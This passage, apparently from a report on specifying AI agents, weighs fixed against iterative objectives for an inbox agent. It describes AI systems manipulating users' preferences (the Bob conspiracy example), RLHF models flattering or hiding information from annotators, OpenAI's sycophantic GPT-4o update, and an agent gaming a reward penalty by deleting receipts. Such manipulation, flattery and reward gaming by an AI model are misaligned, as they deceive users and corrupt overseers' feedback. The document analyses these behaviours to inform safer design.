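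Berry and Wing (1984) suggest in *Specifying and Prototyping* that starting with a specification and starting with a prototype may both succeed because the final program is the team's second time thinking carefully through the problem. A second pass could also explain some of the advantage of staged requests in FeatureLoop, where agents with staged requests returned to the same program several times, while agents with the full specification had only one session. Giving the full-specification agents a second session, with no new information, would show how much of the advantage comes from staging.

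## Does seeing an agent's behavior reveal what users want, or change it?

After several rounds of revision, a user tells the developer that the inbox agent is finally right. The revisions may have brought the agent closer to what the user wanted all along, or the user may have grown used to what the agent does. The second possibility is the most serious objection to iterative specification, because users' approval proves little if they form their preferences in response to what a developer shows them.

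How much an approval reveals about what users originally wanted depends on how often they approve agents that go against those wishes. Suppose they approve 90% of the agents that match what they wanted beforehand and 30% of those that don't. An approval then triples the odds that the agent matches. If a month of use raises the 30% to 80%, an approval multiplies the odds by only 90/80, or about 1.1. The users may be sincerely happy either way, but the developer can no longer infer much from their happiness about what they originally wanted.

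### Which Bob should the system satisfy?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the objection formally. Standard reinforcement learning scores an agent with one fixed reward function. In the paper, the reward function depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, and the person may rate the same action differently before and after the change.

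In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories at each step or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. The original Bob rates this content at −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist rates it at +100. Suppose that the original Bob rates doing nothing at zero. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Whose ratings count | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
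|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

If Bob rates each step as it happens, H steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). The system therefore gains by converting Bob whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. If only Bob's final opinion counts, it gains even when planning a single step.

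Fixed specification resembles the top row, because the agent is judged by the user's original wishes. Iterative specification resembles the bottom row if the developer asks users to judge the agent after they have spent time using it. Carroll and colleagues also compare RLHF to the bottom row, since annotators judge an answer after reading it. A model can then be rewarded for flattering annotators or hiding information from them.

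An inbox agent with a fixed, written reward function usually gains nothing by changing its user's mind. But a developer might try ten versions and keep the one whose users are happiest after a month. That could select a version that is good at changing users' minds, even though nobody intended it.

Relying on Bob's original ratings isn't safe either. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep him one and try to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again may not help, because he may confirm the preference the system has maintained.

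In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would later rate each step of that life at −10.

A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but it wouldn't work in every case. Clickbait is rewarded in one step, and only a system that plans further ahead accounts for the trust it loses later.

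Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages questionable influence or makes the system too cautious. For example, one objective allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

These examples are invented, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could describe influence that most people would welcome. For instance, someone might dread exercise until a trainer helps them enjoy it. We therefore can't identify bad influence from the mathematics alone.

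### A limit on how far an agent may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems inevitably change what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. One of these limits, *bounded influence*, compares the person's preferences with what they would have been under a baseline policy. If π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the baseline and θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, the gap is

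Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where E is the expected value and d is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if the gaps add up to no more than a budget B and each gap is smaller than a cap δ.

Suppose a user with a baseline agent, which only sorts mail, would keep saying that one lost message is as bad as losing 10 minutes. With a bolder agent, the user says 9 minutes after the first week, 7 after the second and 4 after the third. The gaps between the two agents are 1, 3 and 6 minutes, for a total of 10. If the budget B for the total is 12 and the cap δ on each week's gap is 5, the bolder agent stays within the budget but exceeds the cap in the third week.

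Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but it actually limits how far they have moved from the baseline. If the user's figure dropped to 6 minutes in the first week and stayed there, the gaps would be 4, 4 and 4, and the agent would pass both tests, even though the more gradual change failed. To limit speed, the cap would have to restrict how much preferences shift from one week to the next.

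Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran leave it open, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. A first-time user may not develop any preferences about inbox agents without one, and a human assistant would also influence the user's preferences. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as with addiction.

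Under another of their constraints, *reflective endorsement*, the person must approve of what happened when they look back on it. Bob the conspiracy theorist probably would. Although looking back can reveal regret, it can't expose influence that has changed the standard the person judges by.

### Do different proposals lead to different goals?

A developer could test for this kind of influence by checking for *path dependence*, in which the order and content of the proposals affect which goal the user ends up with. *The Boundaries of Automation* writes G₀ for the goal a user first states and Gₜ for the goal they endorse after a long interaction. If the interaction only helps the system understand an existing goal, Gₜ should be largely predictable from G₀. If the interaction shapes the goal, users who start with similar goals may end up with different ones after seeing different proposals.

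The paper suggests studying experts as they design charts to communicate scientific results. An AI assistant would propose and revise charts while researchers tracked both the charts and the experts' standards. An expert who first wanted a simple design might come to care more about whether readers can interpret it.

Different final goals wouldn't prove that the agents had changed what users wanted. *The Boundaries of Automation* notes that incomplete descriptions, learning about the context and ordinary changes of mind can look similar. The two groups of inbox users might just have noticed different preferences they already had. To test this, the developer could show each group the other's agent. If the groups came to agree, they had probably just noticed different things. If they still disagreed, it would be more likely that the agents had shaped their preferences.

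Agreement among users can also be misleading, because it may only reflect the options they were given. The paper warns of *target collapse*, in which a system offers such a narrow set of options that different people settle on similar goals.

### What AI suggestions do to people's judgments

There is good experimental evidence that AI suggestions affect people's judgments, though it comes from single tasks rather than from agents that people use over time. In a pre-registered experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence, to quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme became part of the official answer if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama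 3.1.

Across more than 7,000 annotations, people adopted the models' suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. The models scored significantly higher when the researchers graded them against labels from people who had seen the suggestions. A small influence on each person can be enough to cause this. If two out of five annotators would have chosen the model's suggested label unaided, persuading one more makes it the official answer.

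Annotators who saw suggestions did not fail significantly more comprehension checks than those who didn't, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would otherwise have missed. With subjective labels, it is hard to distinguish such help from *anchoring*, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. Either way, the evaluation credited the models for agreeing with people they had influenced.

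AI can also strengthen the influence of an earlier example. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), 60 people had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a friendly chatbot. Everyone first saw a sample avatar with 14 distinctive features. Some then used the image generator Midjourney for inspiration, some used Google's image search and some had no help.

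The Midjourney group copied more of the sample's features than the other groups. They also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people with no help. Time spent writing prompts may have contributed to the lower number of ideas. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues think people became fixated both while writing prompts and when responding to the images. Some moved on from the sample but then became fixated on Midjourney's images.

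However, people don't simply accept whatever the AI gives them. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two pre-registered experiments, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use an AI assistant as much as they liked, and most of them asked it for at least one full draft. The AI's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another in meaning and style than the texts people submitted, so people had moved well away from what they first saw.

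The final texts of people who wrote with AI were still significantly more alike than those of people who wrote without it in 19 of 28 comparisons. These comparisons overlap because they apply several related measures to the same texts. The effect came mainly from people who kept a lot of the AI's wording. In the story experiment, those who kept little wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone.

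Incentives also affected how much participants borrowed from the AI. Jo and Raghavan offered some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for quality. In the pitch experiment, the typical participant took 87% of their three-word sequences from the AI when the bonus rewarded quality, and 67% when it rewarded originality. This suggests much of the similarity reflects how hard people tried to be different, rather than a lasting change in what they liked. Someone who has to live with an inbox agent may try harder than someone writing a camera pitch for a few dollars. But participants who kept more of the AI's wording had more experience with AI, so familiarity may not protect users from its influence.

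These experiments show that people's judgments and creative work shift toward the AI output they see, which is reason enough to doubt a single approval. But none of them measured people's preferences before and after seeing that output, so they don't show that people come to want what an agent does and continue to want it.

### The argument for precommitment

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. Alice had tried to restrict her later choices because she didn't trust her future judgment. A user who fixes an agent's objective before training makes a similar precommitment, to guard against the agent's influence.

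Precommitment prevents people from fitting their standards to the results. If the two EvalGen users who relaxed their rule about proper nouns had committed to it beforehand, they could have changed the model but not the rule.

Committing to a prediction in advance also makes failure easier to recognize. Schroeder and colleagues had registered the prediction that AI suggestions would make annotators faster. But people labeling the New York quotes averaged 54 seconds per quote unaided and 66 to 91 seconds with suggestions, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. The same annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Without the registered prediction, the researchers could easily have presented the suggestions as a success.

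The written objective is also a record that other people can check. Jo and Raghavan registered their main comparisons and labeled later analyses as exploratory, so readers know which comparisons they had planned. Designers of AI tools rarely keep a similar record of users' goals. Ram and colleagues found that systems in which users and AI develop a goal together seldom track who contributed which part. Over time, users may believe that the system's suggestion was their own idea. A dated description of what they wanted at the start would at least show whether they had the idea before they saw the agent.

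But a researcher whose registered prediction fails reports the failure and learns from it, while a user whose agent achieves a badly chosen objective gets a bad agent. The argument therefore supports keeping the original objective on record more strongly than it supports training on that objective whatever happens.

### The first description has influences too

The most direct reply is that a user's first description of what they want is no freer from influence than their later approval of an agent's behavior. Kanwal and Tran treat elicitation as an intervention in its own right, and the students whose keyboard prices followed an irrelevant number illustrate this. If an interviewer mentions ten minutes as an example of what a lost message might be worth, treating the user's answer as final preserves the interviewer's influence.

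Showing users examples before training can also change what they want. Ram and colleagues observe that users who choose among a system's suggestions would have arrived at a different goal if they had seen a different set. If a developer collects a first description this way and never revises it, it will reflect only the suggestions those users happened to see first.

This reply defeats the claim that the first description is the user's true preference, but much of the case for precommitment still stands. The trained agent's behavior can't have shaped that description, though the interviewer's wording may have. If the user said in March that the agent must never answer personal letters but approves of such answers in June, the developer knows something changed. The March statement doesn't show which view is better, but without it the change might have gone unnoticed.

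The interviewer's influence is also easier to measure. Before training anything, a developer with many users can randomly assign them different wordings of the same question and compare their answers. Measuring the agent's influence this way requires training several agents and waiting while people use them.

### Checking an approval

Showing users several behaviors makes them less likely to settle for the only one they have seen, but the selection of behaviors can also bias their choice. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) asked 50 people to pick their favorite from sets of eight posters. Some sets ranged from very plain to very busy, while others contained only similar designs. People chose one of the two central designs 56% of the time in the varied sets and 34% in the similar ones.

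Chen and Jiao conclude that greater variety pushes people toward the middle, but their comparison is unreliable. Four of the eight posters in each similar set were at the center, and Chen and Jiao say they counted only two of them. If people liked the other two just as much, 68% of their choices in the similar sets were central, a larger share than in the varied sets.

The 56% is still well above the 25% expected from random choices. But people may simply like moderately busy posters. To find out, researchers would have to shift the range, so that the same poster was in the middle of one set and at the edge of another. A developer could run a similar test by showing a moderately cautious inbox agent to some users alongside bolder agents and to others alongside more cautious ones. If both groups favor whichever agent is in the middle, their choices depend more on the range they were shown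 than on the agents themselves.

Varying the order of the examples deals with a different influence. Across many users, a random order stops the average from favoring whatever came first, but the order still affects each person. Chen and Jiao randomized where each poster appeared on the screen, and people still favored the center. They suggest showing a few options at a time, but they didn't test this, and it would make order matter more.

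Asking the user again later helps if the influence fades, as it largely did within a week for the students who had chosen between two jobs. The test works less well if the user keeps using the agent in the meantime, because the influence continues, so the developer would learn more by pausing the agent for a week first. Even then, a preference that has locked in will pass the test, as Bob's would.

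People who have never seen the agent can help detect its lasting influence on users. In the labeling experiment, the unaided annotators served this purpose, and without them the models' higher scores would have looked like better performance. For an inbox agent, outsiders can check whether it kept every receipt, as the user's first description required. They are much less useful for judging whether a reply to the user's cousin is warm enough, since they would apply their own tastes.

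A developer with many users can get around this by randomly delaying access for some of them, which creates a similar group that has not yet used the agent. If both groups judge the same cleared inboxes and only the experienced users approve, experience with the agent has changed their judgment. They may have learned something useful about the agent or become used to it, so the developer still has to ask for their reasons.

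None of this works for an agent with a single user, who can't be in both groups. The closest substitute for the judgment of someone who has never seen the agent is the user's own first description of what they wanted.

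## How should a training pipeline treat the first description?

A developer who records a user's first description must still decide how much authority to give it in training. The simplest pipeline turns the description into an objective and treats it as the definition of what the user wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest instead treating a stated objective as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

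### Why Alice never mentioned lava

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function for those. The robot then comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't penalize, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight in.

In the places Alice was thinking of, a lava penalty in her reward function would not have changed the agent's behavior, so she had no reason to add one. Leaving it out doesn't mean that she approves of driving through lava.

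Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. Let w be one candidate for what the designer really wants, and M the environment the designer had in mind. Then

P(w | stated, M) ∝ P(stated | w, M) P(w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(w) is how plausible the candidate was before the designer wrote anything. P(stated | w, M) is how likely the designer would be to write this particular reward function if they wanted w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in M:

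P(stated | w, M) ∝ exp(β × average value, according to w, of the behavior the stated reward produces in M).

β represents the designer's skill. If β is zero, the stated reward carries no information. If β is large, the designer almost always writes a reward that works about as well in M as any other could. But even a perfect designer's reward is evidence only about M, which contained no lava, so it doesn't show how the agent should treat lava.

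### Mail the user never considered

Suppose the inbox user and the developer talked about newsletters, receipts and work mail, and the developer wrote an objective that leads the agent to keep receipts. To see what this reveals, start with even odds on whether the user wants receipts kept. Suppose also that the developer would write this objective with probability 0.9 if the user did and 0.1 if not (all the numbers in this example are invented). The probability that the user wants receipts kept is then

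(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Letters of condolence never came up. The developer would have been equally likely to write the same objective whether or not the user minded automated replies to them, so the objective is not evidence either way.

The agent still has to do something when such a letter arrives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot plan for the worst case among the plausible reward functions. Say a reply is worth 1 point if the user doesn't mind and −50 if they do, and leaving the letter alone is worth 0. With a 99% chance that the user doesn't mind, replying is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 points on average. An agent that maximizes its average score would reply, while one that plans for the worst case would leave the letter for the user.

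This result depends on giving "leave it alone" a score of zero under every candidate. A worst-case planner tends to fall back on whatever option the developer treated as neutral, so the developer should choose that option deliberately. Leaving mail for the user is a sensible neutral option for a condolence letter, but less so for an invitation that expires in an hour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated maps. "Alice" imagined maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that treated the stated reward as evidence avoided lava much better than robots that took it literally, even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All the methods did worse when the software first sorted every patch of ground into grass, dirt or target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target. An inbox agent that sorts all mail into newsletters,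 receipts and work could similarly misclassify a letter of condolence, so it needs a category for mail that doesn't fit the others.

No real designers took part in these experiments. The formula also treats errors in the stated reward as fairly random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors for later work. This gap is serious for first descriptions because an interviewer's example can bias a user's answer in a predictable direction. Worst-case planning also makes a robot miss unexpected rewards, such as a pot of gold, because it avoids all unfamiliar ground.

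The method is best justified when the user has a preference but hasn't noticed it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, assumes that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". A user who would have recoiled from an automated condolence reply a year ago fits that description. If the user hasn't formed a preference yet, the even odds don't describe uncertainty about an existing fact, and inference can't find one. Caution still makes sense then, because leaving the letter alone lets the user decide later.

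A developer can use the main idea without the mathematics by recording both what the user said and which cases they considered. Without that record, nobody can later distinguish mail the user was happy for the agent to handle from mail they never considered.

### Finding the inbox where the objective fails

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the next step to be asking the designer about whatever remained uncertain. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that does this by choosing which environment the designer should look at next. The designer first writes a reward that works in a few environments. An algorithm then works out which other rewards are still plausible and searches a large collection of environments for the one where the designer's response should narrow the possibilities most. The designer watches what the agent would do there and revises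 the reward, and the process repeats.

The algorithm scores a new environment M′ by the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

gain(M′) = H(w) − E[H(w after the designer's response to M′)].

A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit when the odds are even and 0 when the answer is certain. In the inbox example, the question about condolence letters has 1 bit, and the question about receipts, where the odds are 90 to 10, has about 0.47. The developer should therefore show the user an inbox with a condolence letter first. The developer would learn nothing from an inbox with thousands of newsletters if every plausible objective handled them the same way.

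He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. With simulated designers, it found better rewards faster than picking situations at random or picking the most crowded ones. Crowded roads were often uninformative because earlier revisions had already dealt with them. One situation the method proposed was a rather empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed.

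They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the driving they preferred, over four rounds with each method. The rewards from the assisted method led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the track. But those rules don't cover all bad driving. In some of the situations the experts found most revealing, the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any rule, so a developer who searched only for violations would have overlooked those situations.

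The method needs a simulator and a collection of environments that covers the situations the agent will face. A user's old mail could provide much of that collection. It would contain letters of condolence even if nobody had thought to mention them, but it can't show how the user's friends would react to automated replies.

He and Dragan say their algorithm influences the evidence the designer will provide. This helps if the designer has a true reward in mind. If the user is still forming preferences, choosing which inboxes they see could also influence what they end up wanting, and the developer needs the same safeguards as with any other demonstration.

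Designers can also write a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents an algorithm that treats these rewards as separate pieces of evidence about a common one. According to He and Dragan, this work shows that the approach is less of a burden on designers. An inbox user could describe what they want for their work account and then for their personal account. If the two descriptions differ on how serious it is to lose a message, though, the user may want different things in each account, and averaging the two would suit neither.

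Much of the recent work on revising rewards automates the revisions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists 12 methods with a feedback loop, most of them published since 2025, and only one relies on a person's judgment in the version implemented there. Most of the others rank rewards by a benchmark score or an AI judge. They take the task description as given, although the paper's researchers found inaccurate descriptions in their own work. The researchers also expect language models that write rewards to widen the gap between high scores and natural behavior as the methods improve, unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness. A faulty first description would then do more harm as automation improves.

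### When a pilot pays

A pilot lets the user try a trained agent before the developer settles on an objective. It is worthwhile if it corrects enough wrong descriptions to cover its cost. The numbers below are invented, but the same arithmetic works with any others.

Suppose the first description is right with probability p = 0.6. If it is wrong, a pilot exposes the error with probability q = 0.7, and revision then fixes it with probability r = 0.8. A right agent is worth 100 and a wrong one 20. Without a pilot, the agent is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 on average. A pilot adds

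(1 − p) × q × r × (100 − 20) = 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 80 = 17.92,

less whatever it costs to run. A pilot that costs 10 is therefore worth running, and one that costs 20 isn't.

This assumes that a pilot never makes a good description worse. If it talks 10% of the users who had a right description into a worse one, the loss is 0.6 × 0.1 × 80 = 4.8, and the gain falls to 13.12. With s for the share of users talked out of a right description, a pilot pays when

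80 × [(1 − p)qr − ps] > cost.

Here even a free pilot would do harm if s were above about 37%. If the first description were right 90% of the time, that threshold would be about 6%, so pilots are riskiest for users who already know what they want.

The developer could also run several pilots in a row. If q, r and s stay the same each time, each pilot adds less than the one before:

| Pilot | Gain if s = 0 | Gain if s = 10% |
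|---|---|---|
| First | 17.92 | 13.12 |
| Second | 7.88 | 4.46 |
| Third | 3.47 | 1.52 |

If each pilot costs 5, the developer should run two pilots when there is no influence and one when there is. The later figures are probably too high, since errors that survive one pilot tend to be harder to find.

The value of q depends heavily on how common the problem is. If one message in 1,000 is a letter of condolence, a pilot that samples mail at random needs about 1,200 messages for a 70% chance of including at least one. The user still has to notice how the agent handled it.

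All of this also assumes that the description was right or wrong before the pilot. If the user had no preference beforehand, p has no clear meaning. A user might ask for an empty inbox, try one that keeps this week's mail sorted by sender, and decide they prefer that. The calculation counts this as a gain of 80 if they had wanted the sorted inbox all along, and as a loss of 80 if their description was right and the pilot led them to abandon it. If they had no view until they saw both inboxes, neither figure is correct.

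The developer could instead value each agent by how satisfied the user is after using it for a while. If the user would be equally happy with either inbox, both are worth 100 and the pilot gains nothing on that point. But one inbox might leave the user worse off regardless of taste, for example because they miss more deadlines. A pilot that measures missed deadlines can therefore be worth running even when the user has no prior preference about how the inbox looks.

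### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

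OpenAI had run a pilot of sorts, an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different users. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but that didn't help because none of the tests OpenAI required before release tracked it. In the pilot calculation's terms, q was low for this error, because asking people whether they like an answer is a poor way to find sycophantic answers. A larger A/B test would only have measured people's approval more precisely.

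The case is weaker evidence that exposure to a model changes what people want. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Users in the test may have enjoyed individual answers but would have tired of the flattery later. Or the people who complained may not have been the same people who had liked it. Neither account includes figures from the test that could settle this.

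OpenAI limited the damage because it still had the previous version. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a similar reversal that June, when the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after less than a week. The update was meant to improve answer length, but automated monitoring detected more content flags. A developer who revises an inbox agent should likewise keep the old version ready to restore.

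Afterward, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. That rule gives less weight to users' immediate reactions and more to standards the company sets in advance.

### What to settle before training

Prohibitions belong in this group because users can often state them without comparing options or deciding on a trade-off. It is easier for a user to judge "Never answer personal letters" in advance than to judge how many saved minutes are worth one lost message. A prohibition also loses much of its purpose if the user's later approval of the agent is enough to cancel it.

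AI companies make a similar division in the documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has top-level "root" rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither users nor the developers of other products can override. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic also sets some hard constraints, but it relies mainly on the model's judgment and tries to explain its guidance, partly so the model can handle situations that rules might not cover. Inbox users can give reasons too. An agent told to "keep receipts because I need them for my tax return" has a reason to keep a charity's letter about a donation, which it might not keep if told only to "keep receipts".

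A penalty in the reward function is a weak way to enforce a prohibition. If deleting a receipt subtracts 50 points and clearing a message adds one, the agent gains by deleting a receipt whenever that lets it clear 51 more messages. Withholding the ability to delete receipts is safer. OpenAI suggests recording what an agent may do in a structured form, with fields such as permitted tools, maximum cost and a time limit, so that the surrounding software can enforce these limits. Enforcing them in software would also protect a user whose agent loses an instruction partway through a long session.

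Decisions about irreversible actions need to come early because iterative specification depends on being able to correct mistakes, and retraining the agent won't bring back deleted mail. In a Model Spec example that closely resembles the inbox case, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The recommended response is to offer to show the list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The Model Spec also recommends backups and trial runs, but warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can get them into the habit of approving everything.

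The developer should also set aside some test inboxes before training and not use them to guide revisions. A developer who revises an objective until the agent passes every visible test learns little about how it will treat new mail, and rewards chosen by trial and error tend to overfit to one training setup. The tests should cover each requirement in the first description, since OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without a test for one of its written standards. If the user later changes a requirement, the developer can add a new test and keep the old test's result for comparison.

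Finally, the developer and user should agree on who may approve changes, because once an agent is running, the people who built it have an interest in deciding that its behavior is acceptable. The Model Spec requires an agent to stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest, unless the original user or developer approves a change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Spec itself, and that people from several parts of the company approve the final version. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* asks Anthropic for a stronger commitment, proposing that it always consult at least Amanda Askell, who works there, and the latest Claude Opus model about changes to the constitution, and announce publicly if it actively overrides either of them.

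A developer can settle these things early and still change them later. OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec's levels of authority in September 2025, added a root-level section about people's real-world relationships that October, and published further updates in December 2025 and August 2026. But under the October 2025 text, each model is supposed to follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones, so the rules change only between models. A developer can do the same with an inbox agent by changing a prohibition only between training runs, with a dated reason and the agreed person's approval.

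### What to leave open

Tone is a good candidate for later revision because people often can't describe what they want until they see examples, and mistakes are usually easy to correct. OpenAI treats tone and style as defaults that a model can adjust to the context even without an explicit request. According to its release notes, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 and more measured in February. In March, it reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…". These changes could have been meant to correct earlier mistakes or to keep up with changing tastes.

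The GPT-4o update shows why even tone needs limits. OpenAI meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, but the updated model was supportive but disingenuous. In the Model Spec, truthfulness is a stricter kind of default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. The developer of an inbox agent could similarly let the warmth of replies vary but forbid the agent to make promises on the user's behalf.

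Trade-offs should stay open to revision because the user's first answer may depend on how the developer asked. The developer can train with a provisional penalty for losing a message, then show the user the results, for example three hours saved a month and two messages misfiled. OpenAI adjusted a trade-off between speed and quality in this way in January 2026, when it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on answers at some settings because users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally reduced the time at another setting, which it restored in February. Users could also choose a setting themselves, which is often better than looking for one trade-off that suits everyone.

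The user and developer should agree on thresholds, such as the share of unanswered messages that the agent may wrongly archive, after a pilot and before anyone runs the agent on the inboxes set aside for the final test. Users need something to compare an error rate with, and a pilot can provide it, for instance by measuring how many messages they misfile without help. If the threshold is still open when the agent wrongly archives 5 of 200 messages (2.5%) in the final test, the developer can easily decide that 3% was always acceptable.
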